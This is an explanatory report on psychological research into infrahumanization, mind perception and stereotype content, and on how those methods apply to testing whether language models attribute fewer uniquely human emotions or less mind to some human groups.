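# Do language models attribute less mind and fewer complex emotions to some human groups?

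## What it means to see a group as less than fully human

Dehumanization means denying a person or group some or all of the qualities that people think make someone human. Familiar examples are extreme, such as propaganda that likens a people to vermin before a massacre. Since about 2000, social psychologists have also measured much milder forms, in which people credit some groups with a poorer inner life than others without calling anyone an animal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned to write from human text, so their writing about people may follow the same pattern. Whether it does depends partly on how dehumanization is defined, because psychologists have measured several different things under nearly the same name.

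Suppose two people each lose a parent, and an observer knows little about them except which groups they belong to. The observer assumes that one feels grief and regrets things left unsaid, while the other feels sad. The observer need not dislike the second person, and may well pity him, but has attributed different kinds of mind to the two. Regret requires remembering what one did and thinking about what one might have done instead, and most people would say that a dog can be sad but can't regret anything.

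Two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck the southern United States, Cuddy, Rock and Norton asked White and non-White participants what an individual Black or White victim was feeling, and whether they intended to help such victims. They reported in *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (2007) that participants believed a victim from the other group felt fewer of the emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as anguish, mourning and remorse. According to Andrighetto and colleagues, this reduced participants' intentions to help.

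### Emotions that people keep for humans

The Katrina study builds on the work of Jacques-Philippe Leyens, a social psychologist at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium. In the early 2000s, he and his colleagues coined the word infrahumanization for a subtle form of dehumanization, in which people credit a group they do not belong to (an out-group) with fewer uniquely human emotions than their own group (the in-group). They held that people do this without noticing, in ordinary relations between groups, even when the groups are not in conflict.

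Researchers came to study emotions by asking what makes us human. *Emotional prejudice can lead to infra-humanisation* (Demoulin, Rodriguez Torres and colleagues, 2004) describes how students in Belgium and on Tenerife listed and ranked the features they thought best define human nature. Both groups ranked intelligence, *sentiment* (*sentimiento* in Spanish) and language highest. *Sentiment* has no exact English equivalent. French speakers use it for feelings that only humans have, and use *émotion* for feelings that animals have too. Hardly any students listed *émotion*.

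To check whether the distinction holds in other languages, Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues (2004) asked people in Belgium, Spain and the United States to rate how far various emotions are unique to humans, using words in English, French, Dutch or Spanish. The answers agreed closely across languages. Participants rated surprise, anger, rage, fear, pain, pleasure and happiness as emotions that humans share with other animals, which psychologists call primary emotions. They rated tenderness, love, hope, guilt and shame as uniquely human, and these are called secondary emotions. They also rated secondary emotions as less intense, harder to see from outside, less dependent on outside events, later to appear in life, and involving more thought and morality. The ratings formed a continuum, so researchers draw their two lists from its ends. These ratings measure what ordinary people believe about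 emotions, so the test doesn't depend on whether a chimpanzee can in fact feel guilty.

The students also listed intelligence and language, but Leyens and colleagues chose to study emotions for two reasons. Members of a low-status group will find it hard to believe that they are cleverer than a high-status group, but they can still believe that they feel more deeply. People also watch their answers about intelligence because they know they shouldn't call another group stupid, whereas few feel a social norm against leaving "hope" off a list of that group's emotions.

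In a 2001 experiment, Leyens and colleagues gave a short attribution task to Canary Islanders and mainland Spaniards, two groups with unequal status and a history of mild friction. Each participant received 26 words, including pleasant and unpleasant primary and secondary emotions, "talent", "intelligence", and filler traits related to competence and sociability. Half of the participants picked about 12 words typical of their own group, and the other half did the same for the other group. Since each person described only one group, nobody had to compare the two openly. The researchers then counted the emotions chosen. If people infrahumanize the out-group, they should pick more secondary emotions for the in-group than for the out-group, and equal numbers of primary emotions for both.

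They found this among both islanders and mainlanders. Mainlanders also rated themselves as much more intelligent than islanders, while islanders rated the two groups as equally intelligent. The islanders, who had lower status, therefore claimed more humanity for themselves only through emotions, as the theory predicted.

Much of the argument depends on the finding that participants also attributed more of the unpleasant secondary emotions to their own group. People who merely wanted to flatter their own group would claim hope and tenderness for it and leave shame to others, so Leyens and colleagues concluded that the pattern reflected something other than favoritism. Psychologists dispute this conclusion, and Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, suggest that the choices may reflect how moral or mature people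 think a group is.

A version of the pattern also appears when participants aren't asked for their views of a group. Paladino and colleagues used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one of their four studies, Belgian participants took 826 milliseconds on average when Belgian names shared a key with secondary emotions and North African names shared one with primary emotions, and 883 milliseconds when the pairings were reversed. The test is an indirect measure, because researchers infer participants' views from something else, here the speed of a key press, rather than asking for them openly as they would with a direct measure.

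### Agency and experience

Psychologists who study mind perception, or how people judge another being's mental capacities, started from a broader question than Leyens did. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people see mind as a single quantity that things have more or less of, or as several.

The study used web surveys about thirteen characters, each shown with a photograph and a short description. The characters were a frog, a pet spaniel named Charlie, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman in advertising, a male accountant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a woman who had recently died, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and the respondent. Eighteen surveys each covered one mental capacity, and six each covered one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. In each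 survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a five-point scale, for example rating which of the two was more able to feel pain. People completed 2,399 surveys in all.

Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score on every capacity. They then used factor analysis, which reduces many correlated measurements to a few underlying dimensions, to find which capacities rise and fall together across the characters. Two dimensions accounted for 97 percent of the variation. The researchers named one experience, the capacity to feel, which covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. They named the other agency, the capacity to think, plan and control oneself, which covered self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on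 agency and low on experience.

Experience alone accounted for 88 percent of the variation and agency for 8, so a single scale from "no mind" to "adult human" would describe most of the answers. Other researchers have proposed models with one, three and five dimensions. The main reason to keep two is that each correlates strongly with a different moral judgment. When participants judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, their answers across the thirteen characters correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they judged which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. People hold a being responsible to the extent that they think it can plan and control itself, and they want to protect it to the extent that they think it can suffer. Gray and colleagues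 connect this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong.

If the same links hold for human groups, a group credited with little experience loses some of its protection from harm, while one credited with little agency may escape some blame but also seem less able to run its own affairs. This is an extrapolation from thirteen characters, none of whom stood for a nationality, a religion or an ethnic group.

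Secondary emotions do not match any one corner of this map. The supplement to the Gray and colleagues paper gives loadings for each capacity, which show how closely it follows each dimension. Hunger follows experience almost purely (0.97, against 0.15 for agency), and so does fear (0.93 against 0.31). Pride, which people count as a secondary emotion, splits nearly evenly (0.71 and 0.69). That makes some sense, since nobody can be proud without some idea of what they have done. But joy, a primary emotion, splits in about the same way (0.67 and 0.60). Denying a group secondary emotions is therefore different from denying it experience or agency, and a study that measures one of these has not measured the others.

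Researchers have since used these questions many times to study artificial intelligence, nearly always to measure how much mind people see in machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in the United States rate 26 entities on two agency items and two experience items from the original survey. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. This report is about the reverse, how much mind language models attribute to people in the text they generate.

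### Warmth and competence

Both of these traditions concern mental life. A third concerns character, and its measure is the easiest for researchers to apply to a language model. In 2002 Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues argued in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that anyone who meets a stranger wants to know what the stranger intends and whether the stranger can carry it out. Stereotypes of groups concern the same two things. Warmth is how well-meaning people think a group is, and competence is how capable they think it is.

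Fiske and colleagues expected many stereotypes to be mixed, with a group seen as warm but not competent or competent but not warm, whereas earlier psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as uniform dislike. They also expected each combination of warmth and competence to evoke a typical emotion. On their account, Americans stereotype elderly people, disabled people and housewives as warm but not competent, and pity them. They stereotype rich people, Asians, Jews and feminists as competent but not warm, and envy them. They see welfare recipients as neither warm nor competent, and feel contempt for them. They see their own group and its allies as both warm and competent, and admire them.

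To test this, 73 students and 38 other adults rated 23 groups on five-point scales for traits such as "competent", "confident", "warm" and "sincere". The students rated rich people 1.74 points higher on competence than on warmth, and elderly people 0.96 points lower on competence than on warmth. About half of the groups had a clearly mixed stereotype. Among the students, a group's perceived status correlated at 0.98 with its perceived competence, and groups that seemed to compete more with "people like me" for jobs and resources seemed less warm (a correlation of -0.68). This second link was much weaker within individual respondents' answers, so it describes the shared view of the groups better than any one person's reasoning.

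Two details of the method bear on language models. First, the instructions told participants to rate how American society views each group and to leave out their own beliefs, so the scores measure stereotypes that people know about, whether or not they hold them. Second, the scores depend on how a group is labelled. In earlier studies by the same team, Black people had scored in the middle on both warmth and competence, which was puzzling. The single label had averaged two opposite stereotypes. When the researchers split it, participants rated Black professionals as competent but less warm, and rated poor Black people near the bottom on both dimensions, close to poor White people.

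A group can score low here without being seen as less than fully human. For example, people who envy the rich do not usually doubt that the rich can think.

### Like an animal, or like a machine

By the mid-2000s, "seeing a group as less human" could mean several things. In *Dehumanization* (2006), Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, tried to organize these meanings by asking what people deny to others when they dehumanize them. He distinguished two kinds of traits. Uniquely human traits, such as self-control, refinement, moral sensibility and higher cognition, set humans apart from animals. Human nature traits, such as emotion, interpersonal warmth and curiosity, are central to being human whether or not animals also have them. In three studies by Haslam and colleagues, traits that participants rated as more uniquely human were no more likely to be rated high on human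 nature, and in some cases were less likely to be.

People dehumanize a group differently depending on which set of traits they deny it. When they see a group as lacking the uniquely human traits, they liken its members to animals and feel disgust or contempt. Colonial and racist images of the "savage" are examples of this, as is infrahumanization. When they see a group as lacking human nature, they liken its members to machines, cold and interchangeable, and feel indifference. Critics of modern medicine describe this second form when they complain that doctors treat patients as objects. The parallel with mind perception is close but not exact. According to In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, agency separates humans from animals, as the uniquely human traits do, and experience separates humans from robots, as human nature does.

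Even groups not usually considered victims of prejudice can be seen as less human in either way. *Animals and androids* (Loughnan and Haslam, 2007) used an indirect test of which ideas people associate with each other. According to Haslam, participants linked artists with human nature traits and with animals, and businesspeople with uniquely human traits and with automata.

A test built on secondary emotions may detect the machine form of dehumanization as well as the animal form. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues cite experiments in which participants withheld secondary emotions both from groups that the researchers had described as machine-like and from animal-like ones.

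How a group comes out thus depends heavily on the measure, as the following cases show.

| Measure | What respondents do | A group (or character) low on one thing and high on another |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion attribution | Pick the words typical of a group | Canary Islanders, as mainland Spaniards see them: fewer secondary emotions, but more sociable |
| Mind perception | Say which of two characters has more of a mental capacity | God: little experience, much agency (the original survey had no social groups) |
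| Stereotype content | Rate a group's warmth and competence as society sees them | Rich people: much less warm than competent |
| Two senses of humanness | Link groups with traits, animals and machines | Businesspeople: low on human nature, high on uniquely human traits |

The islanders are the most instructive entry. A study that measured only warmth would report that mainlanders think well of them.

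### What it means for a language model to "attribute" something

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it predicts that writing well. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, like those on a homework page.

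Most people use a model only after alignment training, in which developers train it further on instructions and on feedback from people or other AI systems to make it helpful and harmless. An aligned model will usually refuse to call a nationality stupid, or will add a caution. Its ratings of groups therefore reflect both the text it first learned from and the later training, and researchers have to compare the same model before and after alignment to separate the two. Alignment training may affect some measures more than others. Leyens and colleagues chose to study emotions because people do not guard their answers about them. Similarly, developers who penalize insults have no obvious reason to penalize a story in which a widow of some nationality is merely sad.

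Infrahumanization is particularly hard to test in a language model because the test compares an in-group with an out-group, and a model belongs to no nation, religion or ethnic group. Researchers can assign it an in-group with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a person of a stated identity, such as a woman from Tenerife. The answers then show how the model portrays a Canary Islander's view of mainlanders, which might be accurate, exaggerated or invented. Researchers can also compare how the model describes people from different groups without assigning it an in-group. That design can show that the model attributes fewer secondary emotions to some groups than to others, but it can't show infrahumanization in Leyens's sense, which requires a perceiver who belongs to one of the groups.

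Whichever design researchers use, "the model attributes less grief to group B" describes a regularity in the model's output. Suppose a researcher writes many short passages about a funeral and changes only the mourner's nationality. If "grief" and "regret" are reliably more probable for nationality A than for nationality B, the model attributes these emotions unequally. The primary emotions serve as a control, as they did in Spain. If "sad" and "afraid" are also less probable for B by the same amount, the model produces less about B's feelings in general, and the gap is not specific to uniquely human emotions.

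We can count the words a language model uses to describe each group's thoughts and emotions without assuming that the model has beliefs. If a news summary says that one family is grieving and another is upset, readers see that difference either way.

Fiske's instruction to rate groups as society sees them creates a harder problem of interpretation. Human participants can report a stereotype they privately reject, and researchers can ask for either the stereotype or the participant's own view. A model learned from text in which some writers express a stereotype, some report it and some argue against it. When it gives rich people a low score for warmth, it may be correctly describing American opinion, and rewording the question may or may not elicit anything other than that description.

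## Is infrahumanization in people a denial of humanity or a preference for one's own group?

Leyens and colleagues argued that infrahumanization is more than favoritism because their participants claimed even unpleasant secondary emotions for their own group. Anyone who uses their test on a language model also relies on this argument, but psychologists at the University of York think the argument is mistaken.

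Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, point out that guilt, remorse and melancholy are unpleasant to feel but don't make a person look bad. Someone who feels remorse after hurting a friend comes across better than someone who feels nothing. A participant who reserves remorse for her own group may therefore be flattering it. Schadenfreude, or pleasure at another person's misfortune, feels good but is unkind. Enock and colleagues call emotions prosocial or antisocial according to how kind or unkind they seem to others. To rule out favoritism, a test needs uniquely human emotions that people would rather not attribute to their own group, such as arrogance and contempt.

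They first asked 60 people to rate 54 emotion words on how unique to humans, how pleasant and how prosocial each emotion is. The participants rated guilt, remorse, resignation and melancholy as unpleasant but not antisocial.

### Thirteen experiments

In each of the first six experiments, 130 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly typical members of their own group and of an out-group feel sixteen emotions. The out-groups were Muslims (rated by Christians), criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored distancing rules during the Covid-19 pandemic, and climate change deniers. Enock and colleagues chose these groups because Leyens had suggested that people are most likely to infrahumanize groups they dislike and would not want to join.

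The results partly matched the classic finding when the emotion words were the usual ones, such as hope and regret for secondary emotions and happiness and fear for primary ones. Participants rated four of the six out-groups lower on both pleasant and unpleasant secondary emotions. But they also rated these groups lower on some primary emotions, which infrahumanization theory does not predict.

Six further experiments used the same groups with new participants and different emotion words. The prosocial secondary emotions were nostalgia, optimism, humility and hope, and the antisocial ones were arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. The primary emotions included love, friendliness, hostility and anger. In all six, participants attributed more prosocial emotions, both primary and secondary, to their own group and more antisocial secondary emotions to the out-group. Climate change deniers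 and people who ignored distancing rules received higher ratings than the in-group on secondary emotions overall, which is the reverse of infrahumanization.

In the last experiment, Enock and colleagues created new groups, so participants had no existing stereotypes about them. Participants estimated the number of dots in briefly shown patterns and were then told that they were "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators". The 130 participants still attributed more prosocial emotions to their own group and more antisocial secondary emotions to the other group.

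The thirteen experiments had 1,690 participants, and their results fit a preference for one's own side much better than a denial of human emotions, though the choice of groups limits this evidence. Five of the seven out-groups are defined by what their members have done or believe, and a participant who thinks child molesters feel little humility may be judging their conduct. The other two, Muslims and dot-estimators, are closer to the groups Leyens had in mind, and participants treated them much like the other five. None of the groups was a nationality, a race or a gender, and Enock and colleagues accept that infrahumanization might still occur with some of these.

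In every experiment, participants also rated the out-group as less evolved, placing it lower on a row of figures that runs from an ape-like creature to a modern human. Minutes earlier, they had credited the same group with more arrogance and contempt, emotions they would hardly attribute to an ape. Open ratings of humanness clearly don't measure the same thing as emotion attribution.

### How many earlier studies have the problem

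In *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025) collected the emotion words from 152 studies published since 2000 and had 600 English speakers rate 250 words. One third rated how unique each emotion is to humans, one third rated how pleasant it is, and one third rated how kind someone who regularly feels it is likely to be.

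In 151 of the 152 studies, the secondary emotions seemed more uniquely human than the primary ones, as the researchers had intended. But in 121 studies, or 79.6 percent, the secondary emotions also seemed kinder. This is a confound, because the two properties vary together and a difference in the answers could come from either. Among the ten most cited papers, 21 of 22 studies had this confound. These include the 2001 experiments by Leyens and colleagues and the Hurricane Katrina study, which compared grief, mourning and remorse with emotions such as panic, anger and rage.

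Researchers could have chosen more balanced words. Across the 250 words, ratings of humanness and kindness were almost unrelated (a correlation of -0.13), and "wickedness" was among the ten words that people rated most unique to humans. Bunce and colleagues had added some antisocial words, so the exact correlation partly reflects their choices, but the ratings still show that there are unkind secondary emotions researchers could use.

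Bunce and colleagues counted a study as confounded if its primary and secondary emotions differed significantly in kindness, so the figure of 79.6 percent does not mean that four out of five findings are wrong. Where a study had separate lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, a significant difference in either pair of lists was enough. With 200 raters, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. The raters also judged English words, while many of the original participants had read Spanish, French or Italian ones. In another 25 studies, the primary emotions seemed kinder than the secondary ones. Favoritism would work against infrahumanization in those studies, so any infrahumanization they found would be hard to explain as favoritism. Bunce and colleagues leave it to others to replicate those 25 studies.

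To test whether the choice of words can produce the effect, they asked 140 right-wing Christians in the United Kingdom to rate Christians and Muslims on the least and most balanced word lists from earlier studies.

| Word list | Emotions | Christians | Muslims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary emotions much kinder than primary | Secondary | 70.2 | 60.6 | 9.6 |
| | Primary | 63.9 | 63.2 | 0.7 |
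| Secondary and primary emotions equally kind | Secondary | 66.7 | 62.1 | 4.6 |
| | Primary | 65.7 | 61.4 | 4.3 |

The lopsided list produced the classic infrahumanization pattern, with a large gap for secondary emotions and almost none for primary ones. With the balanced list, the same people credited their own group with more of both kinds of emotion, by nearly the same amount. A researcher who looked only at the secondary emotions in the balanced list would still have found a gap of 4.6 points and might have mistaken it for infrahumanization. The experiment covered one pair of groups and the two most extreme lists, so it shows that word choice can create the effect, but not how often it has.

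### Crossing humanness with desirability

An invented example shows the confound. Suppose people rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly two groups feel various uniquely human emotions. They give the in-group 5.5 for desirable ones, such as hope and compassion, and 3.0 for undesirable ones, such as contempt and arrogance. They give the out-group 4.5 and 4.0. Both groups average 4.25, so people attribute the same amount of uniquely human emotion to each group, but in a different mix. A researcher who asked only about hope and compassion would see 5.5 against 4.5 and report infrahumanization. Adding unpleasant emotions such as guilt and remorse would not solve this, because people think well of those who feel them.

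A sound test therefore includes all four combinations of humanness and desirability. The next table extends the example to primary emotions and shows how people would rate the out-group under each of three explanations.

| Emotions | In-group | Out-group, if only preference | Out-group, if only infrahumanization | Out-group, if both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary, desirable (hope) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
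| Secondary, undesirable (contempt) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Primary, desirable (happiness) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Primary, undesirable (anger) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Two subtractions can distinguish infrahumanization from preference. The measure of infrahumanization is the in-group's average lead on secondary emotions minus its average lead on primary emotions. It is 0 when there is only preference, and 1.0 when there is only infrahumanization or both. The measure of preference is the in-group's average lead on desirable emotions minus its average lead on undesirable ones. It is 2.0 when there is only preference, 0 when there is only infrahumanization, and 2.0 when there are both. A list of only hope and compassion would cover just the first row, where the in-group's lead is 1.0 for either preference or infrahumanization alone.

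Researchers can also keep two lists of words and match them on desirability. Bunce and colleagues offer a free spreadsheet that compares up to ten words in each list on humanness, kindness and pleasantness. Lists matched on one property can still differ on another. In one published set, hope, empathy, guilt and despair score about the same on kindness as happiness, excitement, scared and sad, but noticeably lower on pleasantness.

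### The case for infrahumanization

Jeroen Vaes, a psychologist who worked with Leyens, rejects the York group's conclusion. In a passage that Bunce and colleagues quote, he writes that many more studies have found dehumanization "over and above intergroup prejudice" than Enock and colleagues would like to admit. In their studies, Vaes and a few others treat humanness as a matter of degree instead of sorting emotions or traits into two lists. Bunce and colleagues accept that these studies are free of the confound, and say that their own work does not falsify the theory.

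Reviewers of both York papers also objected that kindness and pleasantness may be nearly the same, in which case the many researchers who balanced pleasant and unpleasant words had already dealt with the problem. The two correlate at 0.86 in the ratings that Bunce and colleagues collected. The York psychologists reply that height and weight also correlate, yet some people are short and heavy. There are real exceptions here too, since remorse is kind but unpleasant and schadenfreude is pleasant but unkind. But their experiment with Christians and Muslims does not settle whether kindness or pleasantness produced the gap, because the secondary emotions in the lopsided list, such as adoration, delight and love, look more pleasant on the whole than the primary ones, which include anguish, affliction and fear. In either case, the participants were favoring their own group.

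People may both deny an outgroup's humanity and prefer their own group. In *Effectiveness of Perceiving Normal and Extreme Outgroups' Bivalent Emotions in Reducing Infrahumanisation*, Ma and Parkinson (2025) asked 88 British people to rate either Uzbeks or drug addicts on sixteen emotions, which were primary or secondary and prosocial or antisocial. Participants attributed primary emotions to these groups more than secondary ones, as infrahumanization theory would suggest, but only when the emotions were antisocial. They also attributed more antisocial emotions, especially primary ones, to drug addicts than to Uzbeks. Ma and Parkinson conclude that infrahumanization and preference "operate in tandem".

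The York experiments don't rule this out, but 88 people is a small sample, and they rated each out-group against "the average population", never their own group. As Ma and Parkinson acknowledge, people may think their own group is better than average, so someone who rates Uzbeks slightly above average may not rate them above the British.

There is better evidence that open dehumanization is more than dislike. In *The uniquely powerful impact of explicit, blatant dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) pooled earlier studies with 128,022 participants and ran new ones with 3,773 people in four conflicts, including those between Russia and Ukraine and in Israel. Open dehumanization was distinct from dislike, was independently linked to support for violence, and was often meant literally. In an experiment with 753 Americans, Landry and colleagues found that it can also increase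 such support. These findings are strong evidence against the view that all dehumanization is just dislike, but they concern people who say outright that a group is less human. They leave open whether people deny hope or guilt to groups they regard as fully human.

On present evidence, preference for one's own group explains most of what the emotion lists have measured in people better than a denial of humanity does. Infrahumanization beyond that preference remains unproven for most groups.

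### Helping, harming and punishing

The dispute would matter less if infrahumanization reliably predicted how people treat others. The Hurricane Katrina study linked it to less willingness to help. In *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, Enock and Over (2022) reproduced a similar link using words from earlier studies. According to Bunce and colleagues, the link disappeared once they controlled for how prosocial the emotions were.

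The same two psychologists then studied language that likens people to animals. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), 208 British participants read quotes attributed to voters about two invented political parties. The quotes expressed reluctance to support either party, but those about one party also called its members names such as rats, snakes and cockroaches. Enock and Over varied which party was the target of the slurs and which party came first. Participants then rated the members' character traits and said how much they would support harming the party, for example by signing a petition to dissolve it or restricting its funding. A second experiment, with another 208 people, replaced the traits with emotions.

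On a scale from 0 to 100, average support for harm rose from 47.3 to 58.2 in the first experiment and from 42.0 to 50.6 in the second. Enock and Over controlled which party received the slurs, so the slurs caused the rise. The slurs also made participants attribute fewer desirable and more undesirable qualities to the party, but not fewer uniquely human ones.

How the slurs work is less certain. Participants whose opinion of the party's qualities fell furthest also increased their support for harm the most, while changes in perceived humanness barely predicted changes in that support. But this is only a correlation, because Enock and Over did not change participants' opinion of the party separately from the slurs. Some people may simply have reacted more strongly to the quotes overall.

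The trait ratings could also be read as evidence of dehumanization. Slurs raised the ratings for traits shared with animals, and the undesirable traits in that category included "uncultured", "unrefined" and "unsophisticated". Calling a party unrefined comes close to denying it refinement, which Haslam counts as uniquely human. The experiment with emotions avoids this ambiguity, and it found no significant effect of slurs on humanness.

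Research on immigrants provides weaker evidence about cause. Markowitz and Slovic (2020), in *Social, psychological, and demographic characteristics of dehumanization toward immigrants*, told 468 people about someone caught crossing the southern border of the United States illegally and asked how long that person should spend in jail if convicted. People who chose longer sentences rated immigrants as less human. The researchers randomly assigned only whether the immigrant was alone or with a child, so they can conclude that the child's presence reduced the sentence, but not that seeing immigrants as less human increased it.

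*Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* (Markowitz and Slovic, 2021) reports a follow-up in which 672 people chose a jail sentence before rating how evolved immigrants are, so some may have lowered the rating to justify a harsh sentence. Participants who felt colder toward immigrants also tended to choose longer sentences (warmth and jail time correlated at -0.60).

The researchers asked everyone who had rated immigrants as less than fully human to explain why. Of the 123 explanations that they could classify, 49 described immigrants as less than human. Another 35 mostly accepted that immigrants are human but called them unethical or uneducated, or said that they deserved harsh treatment. Seventeen expressed dislike. The other 22 came from people who had given Americans the same score, took the rating back, or said they had misread the question. When participants answered by moving a slider,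 24.9 percent rated immigrants as less than fully human, but only 12.4 percent did when they had to click on one of the pictured figures.

### What a test on a language model needs

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model infrahumanizes a group has to include both desirable and undesirable emotions, primary and secondary, and report all four results. A model without a persona prompt has no in-group, but the researcher can still compare any two groups with the same two subtractions. The first shows whether the model attributes fewer uniquely human emotions to one group, and the second shows whether it portrays one group more favorably.

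The researcher needs to choose the words carefully as well as balance the four lists. Enock and colleagues note that contempt implies looking down on someone, so people may not attribute it to the homeless, though they might well attribute bitterness or envy. Immigrants may seem especially nostalgic or optimistic because of their situation. Each list should therefore contain several words, and the researcher should check that no single word produces the result. Rare words are also a risk. Fewer than three quarters of the people Bunce and colleagues asked knew "schadenfreude", and a language model will seldom use such a word about anybody. Comparing how often the model applies the same word to different groups is therefore safer than comparing "schadenfreude" with "anger" within one group.

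Alignment training could also produce ratings that look like infrahumanization. Suppose a model gives most groups 5.5 for hope and 3.0 for contempt, but gives a minority 5.5 and 2.0 because it was trained to avoid negative statements about that group. The minority's average for secondary emotions is then 3.75 instead of 4.25, even though the model isn't denying it human emotions. If the training lowers the minority's ratings for anger and hostility equally, the average for primary emotions will fall by the same amount and the first subtraction will give 0. Researchers should also ask a model for its ratings in more than one format, because switching from a slider to a click halved the rate of dehumanizing answers among people.

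A result of 0 would not show that the model treats the groups alike. Enock and colleagues give the example of a defendant from a religious out-group who is wrongly seen as less remorseful and more contemptuous. A model that described defendants this way in case summaries could attribute the same amount of uniquely human emotion to all of them and still make some seem to deserve a longer sentence.

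## Asking models to rate minds, warmth and competence

The most direct way to learn how much mind a language model attributes to a group is to ask it for a rating. Researchers have collected such ratings for jellyfish, robots and newborn babies, as well as models' stereotypes of dozens of human groups. But as of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a language model to rate the agency and experience of nationalities, religions, ethnic groups or genders.

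### Sixteen agents and 65 capacities

A 2026 preprint, *Machine Theory of Mind and How Large Language Models Mimic Human Mind*, comes closest in method. The researchers took 65 statements about mental capacities from the survey by Gray and colleagues and from two studies by the psychologist Bertram Malle. They paired each statement with each of sixteen characters, which made 1,040 prompts. In each prompt, they asked how true the statement was of the character, on a scale from 0 to 7, and allowed only a number as the answer. They ran every prompt 178 times, which produced 185,120 ratings.

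The human agents were an adult, a three-year-old, a newborn and a patient in a coma. They differ in age and health, but none represents a nationality, religion, ethnic group or gender. The other agents were three animals, a computer, two robots (one from the present and one from 2075), God, an alien, a zombie, Coca-Cola, a city council and Belgium. Belgium was included as an organization, so a low rating for its capacity to feel joy would not be evidence of how models see Belgians.

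To find out how many dimensions underlie the ratings, the researchers used principal component analysis, which works much like the factor analysis in the original survey. Each component has an eigenvalue, which shows how many capacities' worth of variation it accounts for. The largest component had an eigenvalue of 37.3 out of a possible 65, or 57 percent of the variation, and the next three had 10.0, 4.3 and 2.8. Random data also produce some components, so the researchers simulated random data and kept only the four components that exceeded 95 percent of the simulated ones. The preprint reports that these four account for 81 percent of the variation, but its eigenvalues add up to 84 percent. The totals differ because the preprint gives the smallest component's share as 1.8 percent, when it should be 4.4 percent.

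A separate analysis with seven factors shows more clearly what the ratings distinguish. One factor covered emotion, joy and consciousness, and another covered memory, reasoning and goals. A third covered seeing, hearing, pain and panic, and a fourth covered working out what other people think or see. Two more concerned morality, and the last had no clear content. Joy and pain fell under different factors here, although both had belonged to experience in the original survey.

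The researchers conclude that the ratings have a human-like "backbone" but are compressed, so they separate the capacities less sharply than people's ratings do. If people rate a robot at 6 for memory and 0 for joy, for example, a model might rate it at 5 and 2. Compression would matter in a study of human groups because infrahumanization is a difference in only some of the emotions attributed to a group. If a model's ratings for regret and fear tend to move together, a gap specific to regret will be harder to find.

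Individual answers also varied widely. For 322 of the 1,040 prompts, the 178 answers ranged from 0 to 7, and only 157 prompts produced the same number every time. The median standard deviation was 1.66. If ratings of two nationalities varied that much, a researcher who collected one answer for each would need a gap of about 4.6 points to be confident that the ratings really differed. With 178 independent answers for each, a gap of about a third of a point would be enough.

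Other recent studies of mind attribution have also left out social groups. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) had models rate from 0 to 10 how far "humans", as a single group, have minds of their own. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) compared attributions to animals, God and technology, and found that safety training lowers those to animals and God. The nearest evidence on groups comes from *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025), which had models estimate how intensely people of different races, nationalities and religions felt an emotion on a particular occasion, not whether they were capable of feeling it.

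The gap in the research is easy to miss because "agency" has more than one meaning. Psychologists who study stereotypes often use it to mean competence, so a paper that reports a model's "agency" scores for women or immigrants may have measured how capable or assertive the model makes them seem, rather than whether it attributes thought and self-control to them.

### Fifty words for each group

Research on models' stereotypes has covered far more groups. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) studied ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and a base version of Llama 3, all now well out of date. They used 1,366 terms for 87 categories of people in the United States, such as nurses, Muslims, immigrants and the rich. For each term, they asked each model for 50 single words that most Americans would think describe such people. As in the study by Fiske and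 colleagues, the question was about society's stereotypes, not the respondent's own.

Nicolas and Caliskan sorted the answers in two ways. First, they used a cluster analysis to group 5,871 different answers by similarity of meaning, which put "malicious", "villainous" and "evil" together. The clusters largely matched dimensions that psychologists had already found in people's own descriptions of groups. They then coded the answers with existing dictionaries of more than 15,700 terms, which record the dimension a word is about separately from whether it falls at the high or low end. "Friendly" and "unfriendly" are both about sociability, but "friendly" scores 1 and "unfriendly" scores -1.

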